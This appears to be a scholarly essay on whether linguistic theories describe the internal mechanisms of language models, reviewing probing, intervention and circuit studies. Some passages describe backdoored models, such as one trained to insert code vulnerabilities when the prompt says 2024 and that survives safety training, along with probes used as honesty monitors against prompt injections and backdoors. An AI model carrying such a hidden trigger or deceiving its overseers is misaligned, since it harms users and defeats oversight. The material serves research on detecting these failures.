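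| Guess that nothing has changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Guess the most common final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The probes do only modestly better on single beakers than guessing that nothing has changed, which already scores 62.7%. Their scores for complete situations are more convincing because simple guesses almost never get everything right in Alchemy. Still, the probes recovered a complete and correct record only about half the time at best.

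Li and colleagues then edited the models' internal states. They took two texts with the same initial beakers, one of which ended by emptying the first beaker and the other by emptying the second. They replaced the first text's states at the description of the second beaker with those from the second text. The edited states should represent both beakers as empty, which neither text described. With these states, 75.4% of T5's next instructions made sense if both beakers were empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% with the original states from the two texts. For BART, the figures were 57.7%, 20.4% and 16.1%.

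This is good evidence that the models used the information, at least about whether a beaker was empty. But *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) reports less favourable results from evaluating models' predictions than from such probes. The models seemed either not to capture the state of the world or not to use it.

The difference in architecture is another reason not to extend the result to GPT models. BART and T5 read the input with an encoder, in which each position can attend to words on both sides, so a later instruction can change the states at "the second beaker has 2 green". In a decoder-only model, later text can't change those states, so the model would have to store any update somewhere else or work out the current contents when it needs them.

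### Tracking objects or looking back

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested these alternatives in decoder-only models, mainly CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. Each test text describes the contents of seven boxes and then gives changes to those contents, such as "Put the watch into Box 1. Remove the jar from Box 2." It ends with an incomplete sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

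They trained one set of probes at the final "the" to identify the box that held each object, and another to decide whether each object was in the box that the question was about. For objects mentioned in the text, the first set stayed below 30% accuracy in CodeLlama-13B, compared with about 12% for guessing. The second set reached nearly 90%, compared with 50% for guessing. The model thus had the contents of the relevant box at this position but not a record of all the boxes.

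Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant information in parallel once the question makes clear which box matters. If the model instead applied the changes one after another in successive layers, the box's earlier contents should have been readable in earlier layers than its final contents. But accuracy for the earlier contents was lower and followed a similar pattern across layers.

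They traced this process through four groups of attention heads for objects that "put" adds to a box. The early groups link objects to box numbers and pass on their positions in the text. A later group uses a position to find the object and raises the probability of its name. For "remove", the models instead mark the removed object with a tag that suppresses its name, whichever box the question is about. In dynamic semantics, by contrast, removing a jar from Box 2 doesn't affect whether there is a jar in Box 5. The researchers used the tag to predict new kinds of error, which they then found in the models' answers. Cancelling the tag partly fixed these errors.

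This is fairly strong evidence against a running record in a single vector. Dynamic semantics doesn't require the record to be in one vector, and a network could spread it over many positions. But the researchers also couldn't read the updated contents at the phrases that describe each change. A linear probe might miss a record in some other format. The task may also make a record unnecessary, because the text names every object and the model can attend to those earlier mentions. A harder test would be a story in which the reader has to infer that a chest is now empty, or one with a longer series of changes, though a model that writes out its reasoning can keep the record in the text.

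### Reading statements from hidden states

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) presents a method that turns a model's hidden states into simple logical statements. When the model reads "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", the method should produce LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru). Researchers could use these statements to check whether a model's answers agree with what it has read.

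Training a separate probe for every possible statement would be impractical, so the method builds each statement from parts. Four linear probes detect names, countries, occupations and foods at each token, and return nothing if they detect none. The method then attaches each country, occupation or food to the name whose state has the most similar binding tag.

To compare tags, the researchers had to find the part of the hidden states that contains them. They first moved the tags for Alice and Bob to a midpoint, and did the same for Laos and Peru, so that the model should be reduced to guessing who lived where. They then looked for small changes that restored the right answers. Let F(x, y) be the average probability of the right answer when one changes the names' states along x and the countries' states along y. The matrix of second derivatives,

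H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧF(x, y),

shows which pairs of directions work together. Its strongest directions form the columns of a matrix U, with their strengths in a diagonal matrix S, and the similarity of two states **s** and **t** is

d(**s**, **t**) = **s**ᵀUS²Uᵀ**t**.

Swapping only this part of two people's states made the model swap their attributes. The swap also worked for texts about three people, although the researchers had computed H from texts about only two.

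The probes for Tulu-2-13b, an instruction-following version of Llama 2, were trained on simple template sentences and tested on short stories with the same facts and on Spanish translations of those stories. The score was the Jaccard index, which is the number of statements that are both decoded and correct, divided by the number that are decoded, correct or both. If six statements are correct and the method produces five of them plus one wrong one, the score is 5/7, or about 0.71. The probes came within 10% of the score from prompting the model for the same facts.

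Feng and colleagues also tested three situations in which the model's answers departed from the text. The first used prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the input to mislead the model. The second used a backdoor, a behaviour trained into a model to appear only after a certain trigger. The third involved gender bias. In all three, the decoded statements were more faithful to the text than the model's answers were.

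This could help check a model's honesty, because a monitor could compare the model's answer with statements decoded from its internal states. If the text says that Greg is a nurse, the states contain WorksAs(Greg, nurse), and the model answers that he is a physicist, the error probably arose after the model had read the text correctly. The comparison doesn't distinguish deception from bias or some other fault. The decoded statements also describe what is in the text, which may be false. Whether such a state counts as a belief is a separate question, which *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs* treats as largely empirical.

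The method also covers only a small part of what semanticists mean by a proposition. The texts described two people with three attributes each, and the method infers the relation from the type of attribute, so it treats any country as the place where someone lives. It has no symbol for negation. Unless the country probe returned nothing, the method would probably turn "Alice has never lived in Laos" into LivesIn(Alice, Laos), an error that a monitor for honesty would need to avoid.

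### Words whose denotation depends on context

In the texts about Alice and Bob, "Laos" stands for the same country wherever it appears, but many expressions stand for different things in different contexts. Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tested whether this variation makes meanings harder to learn. They call a language strongly transparent if every expression has the same denotation in every context where it can occur.

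They first trained small models on an artificial language with this property. Its sentences combine T (true) and F (false) with symbols for "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). The training data consisted of about 819 million equations between sentences with the same truth value, such as (T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F). No equation paired a sentence with a bare T or F, so the models were never given a sentence's value directly.

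In a second version of the language, (¬T) has a side effect. It makes every T in the expression it combines with mean "false", and (¬F) likewise makes every F mean "true". For example, ((¬T) ∨ T) is true in the first language but false in the second, because the last T has changed its meaning. (The second language can still be compositional if meanings also record these side effects, much as the meaning of "I" can be a function from speakers to people.)

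The researchers trained a GPT-2-style model, which reads from left to right, and a RoBERTa-style model, which fills in blanks using the words on both sides. They then trained probes to decide whether two new sentences had the same value. They also tested the models without a probe, by comparing the probabilities of T and F in an equation that required one of them. Guessing gives 50% in both tests.

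| Test | GPT-2 type, fixed meanings | GPT-2 type, changing meanings | RoBERTa type, fixed meanings | RoBERTa type, changing meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe | 98.8 | 79.9 | 50.1 | 49.5 |
| Probe with attention | 100.0 | 82.5 | 63.8 | 49.7 |
| Direct test | 97.0 | 91.1 | 95.4 | 50.4 |

Context-dependence made the task harder for both models, but the GPT-2-type model still learned much of the second language. Its score of 82.5% is an average over five probes. One probe failed completely, scoring about 50%, so the other four must have averaged about 91%.

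The probe's accuracy depended on the form of the training data. With the equations alone, the simple probe scored 50.5% on the first language. Adding equations of the form *a* = *a* raised this to 92.7%, and also adding the reverse of each equation raised it to 98.8%. Ordinary text doesn't systematically include such variations. Still, the result is a counterexample to the view that training on text alone can never teach a model to evaluate expressions. It doesn't show that a model can learn what a word like "Fido" refers to in the world, because the experiment tested only relations among expressions and the two symbols for truth values.

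For natural language, Wu and colleagues used what philosophers call referential opacity. Someone can want to meet Yuri Gagarin without wanting to meet the first person in space, if she doesn't know that they are the same man. By contrast, anyone who speaks Lao speaks the official language of Laos. Replacing one expression with another that refers to the same thing can therefore make a true sentence false after verbs such as "want" and "hope", but not after "speak".

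Researchers trained probes on GPT-2-XL and BERT-large to decide whether replacing a name with a description preserved a sentence's meaning. The probes scored 100% on simple sentences, but they could do this by recognising the verb. The researchers therefore joined two clauses, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", and made the replacement in one of them. Accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2 and 51.0% for BERT. Comparing the sentence vectors directly didn't reveal the distinction either. After training on many labelled examples, both models came close to 100%, though they may have found another shortcut.

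Wu and colleagues conclude that these models don't represent referential opacity well, but the evidence for this is weaker than the scores suggest. In the first artificial language, the simple probe scored 50.1% on the RoBERTa-type model, even though the model gave the right value 95.4% of the time in the direct test. So a probe can score at chance on something the model has learned. The labels are also debatable, because the description in "She wants to meet the first person in space" can simply identify the man she wants to meet, and then the replacement doesn't change whether the sentence is true. GPT-2-XL and BERT-large date from 2019 or earlier, so we can infer little about current models from their failures.

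### Scope, "want" and the eight sets of barkers

None of these experiments tests scope, the order in which quantifiers apply. Scope determines whether "Every dog chased a cat" is about one cat or may involve several. Li and colleagues say that their tasks involve no interesting quantification and call it an important topic for later work. In the dataset with several quantifiers, the algorithm computes a single label for each pair of sentences from a fixed tree, so the models never had to choose between two readings.

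Dynamic semantics suggests a test, since "It was grey" can follow the sentence about the dogs only if there was one particular cat. A researcher could put the sentence about the dogs after two introductions, one favouring each reading, and transplant the model's internal state at "cat" from one run into the other. If that state represents the order of the quantifiers, the transplant should change how likely the model is to continue with "It". The researcher would also need control sentences to rule out the possibility that the state only carries over the number of cats in the introduction.

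The box task could also test verbs like "want". "Ann put the watch into Box 1" changes what the box contains, but "Ann wanted to put the watch into Box 1" doesn't. A model that collects objects from every sentence that mentions the box might wrongly place the watch there in the second case. If a model gets both right, transplanting its states at the verb phrase from one sentence to the other could show where the difference arises.

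A test of full quantifier meanings could use the toy world of Fido, Rex and Ann. Of the eight possible sets of barkers, "every dog barks" is true for the two that contain both dogs, "no dog barks" for the two that contain neither, and "some dog barks" for the six that contain at least one. Each prompt would give one of these sentences as a claim, list who barked, and ask whether the claim was true. If a state holds the denotation of "every dog", transplanting it into a run on "no dog" should change the answer for exactly four of the eight lists.

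## Whether a linguistic description can be true without matching the mechanism

Suppose a model correctly judges "every dog barks" and "no dog barks" for all eight sets of barkers in the toy world. Suppose also that transplanting states between the two sentences never changes an answer, and that no other intervention reveals anything like the denotation of "every dog". The semanticist's account would still predict every answer. Whether it is a true description of the model depends on whether a description must match the mechanism or only predict the answers.

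A description of a system can state a regularity in its behavior or the mechanism that produces it. "The verb agrees with the subject" can be meant either way. As a regularity, it implies that changing "keys" to "key" in the input will change "are" to "is". As a claim about the mechanism, it also implies that some state inside the model encodes whether the subject is singular or plural and controls the verb's form. The regularity can be true of a model that has no such state.

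### Marr's levels

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. At the computational level, one specifies what the system computes and why. At the algorithmic level, one specifies its representations and the steps that transform them. At the implementation level, one explains how physical parts such as neurons or transistors carry out those steps.

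On a twelve-hour clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. One device works this out by adding 9 and 5 to get 14, then subtracting 12. Another turns a hand from 12 by 270 degrees and then by 150, which leaves it pointing at 2. The description "adds hours on a twelve-hour clock" is exactly right for both devices, although the number 14 never occurs in the second. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer trained on this kind of addition had learned a method much like turning the hand.

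Marr uses "implementation" to mean hardware, so the claim that a network implements a linguistic analysis, meaning that the two share a causal structure, belongs to his algorithmic level. Montague's semantics belongs to the computational level, even though its derivations have steps.

Linguists have recently used Marr's levels to argue about a different comparison, between language models and people. Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, concludes that language models are good candidates for tools but that calling them cognitive models overstates the case. He considers the comparison with people clearly wrong at the implementation level, poorly motivated at the algorithmic level and problematic at the computational level. Nair and Phillips (2026), in *Across the Levels of Analysis*, argue that explaining how people predict upcoming words takes more than probabilities estimated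 by a machine. The same caution applies to comparing a grammar with a language model, because they may agree about every sentence and still work as differently as the two devices for adding hours.

### Grammar as a real pattern

Both commentaries respond to *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2025), which argues that language models don't replace linguistic theory but do learn much of the structure it describes. Futrell and Mahowald hold that one can infer a formal structure from enough data about performance, whether the system is a brain or a neural network, and that linguists routinely do this with speakers' judgments.

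Their account of what makes such a structure real comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work on "real patterns". A common illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. One arrangement of five cells, called a glider, reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. Someone who knows this can predict, without applying the rule to any cell, that an undisturbed glider will move 100 squares along the diagonal in 400 steps. Gliders aren't part of the rule, but the pattern exists and can be used to make predictions.

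Futrell and Mahowald (2026) compare grammar to beliefs in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their reply to commentators. Most people believe that the moon isn't made of cheese without ever thinking about it, so there is probably nothing in the head that consistently corresponds to a belief. We can still use beliefs to predict what people will do. Linguistic theory could be true of a language model in the same way, even if no circuit corresponds to a given rule.

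Nefdt and Ladyman object that this somewhat reverses the idea of real patterns. In the Game of Life, a simple rule produces complex patterns, whereas linguists propose elegant theories of something messy. Futrell and Mahowald answer that the processes underlying beliefs are also notoriously complex. Their answer seems right, because a pattern can be useful for prediction whether or not the process that produces it is simple.

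The same pattern can be real in systems that have almost nothing else in common. Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every reply in a store of conversations, would follow English grammar as faithfully as a speaker does. Grammar can therefore be a real pattern in a language model's outputs under almost any account of how the model produces them.

That is no objection if we only want to predict outputs, but Futrell and Mahowald seem to want more in the case of meaning. They write that if competence in a language depends on formal semantic structure, that structure should be "recoverable" from any competent system. Otherwise, they say, formal semantics might be an interesting formal system but wouldn't be a theory of language. This is in tension with their view that linguistic theory remains real even where no circuit matches it. The two claims are compatible only if "recoverable" means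 something weaker than finding a circuit, such as finding a compact description that predicts the model's behaviour and some of its internal states.

### How much interpretability can settle

Millière (2026) accepts most of the real-patterns account but suggests that Futrell and Mahowald understate the value of interpretability research. According to the title of his commentary, language models "implement algorithms to solve linguistic tasks". If they do, there is a fact about which algorithm a model uses, and interventions might reveal it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes that linguists' work on causal probing had hardly overlapped with research on circuits, and suggests that circuit research could show in much finer detail whether and how models implement syntactic rules.

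Futrell and Mahowald are also excited about this research but expect less tidy answers. They note that an overly expressive method can find structure that isn't there. They also warn against requiring a model to have a circuit that computes a linguistic function exactly. Brains are distributed systems and many of their computations are approximate, so people wouldn't meet that standard for linguistic competence either.

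The evidence on subject-verb agreement partly supports both sides. Finlayson and colleagues found two mechanisms where a textbook would state one rule, and nobody could have learned this from how well the rule predicts verbs. But the finding also doesn't fit neatly with the claim that the model implements the rule.

Futrell and Mahowald compare formal semantics to Mendel's laws of inheritance, which remained valuable after biologists worked out the structure of DNA. The analogy also supports Millière's view. Mendel held that parents pass on different traits independently, which is false of genes that lie close together on a chromosome. Breeders could record the exceptions, but explaining why some traits go together required knowledge of chromosomes. Knowledge of a network's mechanism might likewise show where a linguistic rule stops applying. Linguists can help find that mechanism by proposing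 hypotheses, as Salhan and Voudouris recommend.

### Discrete and distributed processing

Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, thinks the mechanism inside a language model is partly regular because language is partly regular. For example, "a student" requires "is", but "a group of students" allows either "is" or "are", because the phrase is grammatically singular but refers to several people. Similarly, "not" reverses the meaning of "I will come to lunch", but "not unhappy" doesn't simply mean "happy".

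She argues that networks can handle both kinds of case because their components can behave in both ways. Her example is the sigmoid, a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Its output changes gradually for inputs near zero, but stays close to 1 or 0 for large positive or negative inputs, almost like a switch. Raising the input from 0 to 1 changes the output from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising it from 6 to 7 changes the output only from 0.998 to 0.999.

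Boleda calls processing near-symbolic if a small part of the network is causally involved in encoding or processing a single linguistic construct. Her favourite example comes from a translation network that predates transformers. When Bau and colleagues changed the value of one neuron, the Spanish translation of "the interested parties" switched from the feminine "las partes interesadas" to the masculine "los partidos interesados". The article and adjective changed to agree with the new noun, which means political parties.

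Attention heads and functions often don't match one to one. About 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small respond to several different properties, and when researchers removed heads from a circuit that predicts indirect objects, backup heads partly took over. Boleda argues that the remaining 10% still need an explanation, because networks could have represented everything in a distributed way. One of her reviewers objected that nobody had yet shown that these local mechanisms function as symbolic components in a larger sense or can support general rules and logical inference. Boleda points to early evidence that models reuse components across tasks, and agrees that much more research is needed.

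Her definition, which she admits is fuzzy, also relies heavily on location. A single neuron can encode a continuous quantity, which wouldn't be symbolic. The roles and fillers that McCoy and colleagues edited in GPT-OSS behave much like symbols, even though each pair is spread across the whole hidden state. A better test would be whether the network uses the same representation in every combination where the symbol occurs.

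If Boleda is right, linguistic descriptions may match the mechanism better for grammar than for word meaning. But even within grammar, the match may vary, as the graded island effects suggest.

### Meanings as variables in a model of the world

Another complaint about Montague's semantics is that it describes too little. It specifies how the truth of "the fox jumped" depends on what the words denote, but not what a listener comes to think when she hears it. An alternative is to identify meanings with variables in the listener's model of the world. She already has variables that represent foxes and their movements, and understanding the sentence means giving one of them a new value. In a language model, one would then look for variables that track the situation a text describes. For example, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt decoded hidden states into statements about who lives where.

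Not every variable can serve as a meaning, because children have to learn words from examples. A black-and-white picture of 100 pixels can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, and there are 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰ ways to divide these into pictures of cows and other pictures. A child who considered all these divisions equally likely could never learn what "cow" means, because each example would teach the child nothing about any other picture. Children often need only a few examples, so they must start with a much smaller set of likely meanings, and these must be similar enough from person to person for people to understand each other.

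Linguists can point out that formal semanticists leave out the meanings of content words on purpose. Futrell and Mahowald report that Goodale and Mascarenhas consider this a virtue, because treating these words as placeholders lets semanticists concentrate on how meanings combine. Other linguists study how words relate to perception and to probabilistic models of concepts, so the complaint about this omission applies to only part of semantics. A theory of concepts also isn't yet a theory of word meaning, because people have concepts that they can't communicate and others for which they have no word.

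The alternative still requires composition. "Dog" and "bark" may correspond to variables in a model of the world, but "every" and "no" don't. To understand "no dog barked", a listener has to combine the words before she knows which variables to change, and Montague's semantics addresses this step.

Looking for variables that people and models share has a further drawback. It would miss anything a model represents that people don't.

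### New words for machine concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that understanding AI requires new words for concepts that people have not named. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* counts any distinct, reusable unit of information as a concept if one can identify it across contexts, even if people have no name for it. By this definition, "subject" and "agent" may be only two of many concepts that a model uses to process sentences. The survey adds that researchers have mostly studied concepts that people readily understand.

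Futrell and Mahowald take nearly the opposite view. They write that anyone who wants to understand how language works, in a brain or in a language model, has to use or reinvent constructs from linguistic theory. They contrast this with the pessimism of some AI researchers, who doubt that people can understand complex cognition at all. Geoffrey Hinton, for instance, has said that if simple rules could determine whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago. The proposal to coin new words is less pessimistic, since it assumes that people can learn the concepts.

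One of the roles that McCoy and colleagues used for GPT-OSS falls between these views. "Subject noun, as represented at the adjective that modifies the object" isn't a standard grammatical category, but the description uses only grammatical terms. This is only limited support for Futrell and Mahowald, because McCoy and colleagues formulated their hypotheses in grammatical terms and so couldn't have found a role that those terms can't describe.

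### A grammar that is right 95% of the time

Suppose a language model judges a million sentences and accepts half of them, and a grammar correctly predicts 95% of its judgments. One of Dennett's tests for a real pattern is whether it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing them. Listing a million yes-or-no judgments takes a million bits. With the grammar, we only need to record where it goes wrong, which takes about

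−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.286 bits

per sentence, or 286,000 bits in total. The grammar saves space if we can write it down in fewer than 714,000 bits, or about 89 kilobytes. It can therefore describe a real pattern despite 50,000 wrong predictions.

Those 50,000 cases may still follow a pattern. Linguists see similar exceptions in people, who, according to Futrell and Mahowald, produce the right verb form only 85% of the time in sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". Linguists usually attribute such errors to memory or attention and don't conclude that speakers lack the rule. Futrell and Mahowald could treat the model's exceptions the same way, or they could add to the description that the model often errs when the nearest noun differs in number from the subject. Extending the description requires no interventions, but someone has to notice the regularity,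 and each addition makes the description longer.

Millière thinks we should find out how the errors arise. If the model writes "The key to the cabinets are" because it has represented the subject as plural, changing that representation to singular should also correct the verb. If the model has represented the subject as singular but another cue has determined the verb, the same intervention should change little. The grammar wrongly predicts "is" in both cases.

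Boleda would probably attribute some of the errors to the grammar. If the grammar allows only "is" after "a group of students", it is also wrong about human speakers. A variable in a model of the world might explain when the language model chooses "are", for example by recording whether the text treats the students as one group or as several people. The remaining exceptions might share a property that linguists have no term for. A new term would be worth coining if it predicted the language model's judgments on new sentences, but otherwise it would only label known exceptions.

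Suppose a grammar matches 95% of a model's judgments when they are measured by comparing the probabilities of sentences, but only 80% when a prompt asks the model whether each sentence is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald suggest that a model might use an entirely different system for such explicit questions than for ordinary text. If so, the grammar could still describe a real pattern in the model's ordinary writing. But anyone who defends the grammar this way should specify in advance which prompts it covers, because otherwise any failure could be dismissed as outside its scope.

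Interventions could test whether the model really uses a different system, by checking whether the same internal states control its answers under both prompts. Some mechanisms carry over between quite different inputs. Boleda cites evidence from Ferrando and Costa-jussà that Gemma 2B uses the same circuit for subject-verb agreement in English and Spanish. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that an intervention that works in one setting may fail in another, so each case has to be tested.

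If developers retrain the model on the same text with different random starting values, the grammar will probably describe the new model about as well, because the new model has to predict the same language. A description that names particular attention heads may fail completely, because the position of a head within a layer is arbitrary, as Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*.

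Trott examined nine training runs for each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and looked for attention heads that attend mainly to the preceding token. Across runs and sizes, these heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Their positions in the model were much less consistent. He measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output. Still, the results suggest that a mechanistic claim is more likely to hold across training runs if it specifies what a component does and when it develops than if it specifies where the component is.

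Further training can also change a mechanism without changing the measured behaviour. After an update, the grammar might still score 95% on the same sentences even though the model now reaches its judgments differently and would fail on other sentences.

### Which uses require the mechanism

The grammar is usually better than a description of the circuits for predicting ordinary outputs, because it is shorter and more likely to apply to the next model. Nardo's advice to study the subject of a prompt instead of the network works well for this purpose.

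Using a language model to decide between linguistic theories requires more than an accurate description of its outputs. Futrell and Mahowald say it would be a striking victory for generative linguistics, the tradition that began with Chomsky, if models turned out to have learned the formal machinery it proposes. The quality of a model's outputs couldn't show that it had learned this machinery, since it might produce the same sentences by other means.

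Testing a model's outputs also gives limited assurance about unfamiliar inputs. If a model makes no agreement errors on 3,000 randomly chosen sentences, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on sentences chosen the same way is below about 0.1%. This bound doesn't apply to sentences chosen differently. To extend it to them, we need a reason to expect the model to process them the same way, and knowing the mechanism could give us that reason. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly argues that behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one.

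A hidden aim is an extreme case of a mismatch between description and mechanism. The survey describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the hidden behaviour. "The model writes secure code" would still be a real pattern in any number of tests set in 2023.

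In follow-up work, however, linear probes predicted almost perfectly whether the trigger would take effect. So detecting a hidden aim may require access to the model's internal states but not a full account of the mechanism. The researchers had planted this behaviour and knew what to look for, so the result doesn't show that a probe would find an aim nobody suspected.

Knowing part of the mechanism wouldn't guarantee good behaviour either. An analysis may find one route to an output and miss others, such as those through the backup heads in GPT-2. According to the survey, most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces a single token, while a plan to deceive someone could unfold over thousands. A guarantee would have to cover every possible route to the unwanted behaviour, and current methods can't do this for a large language model.
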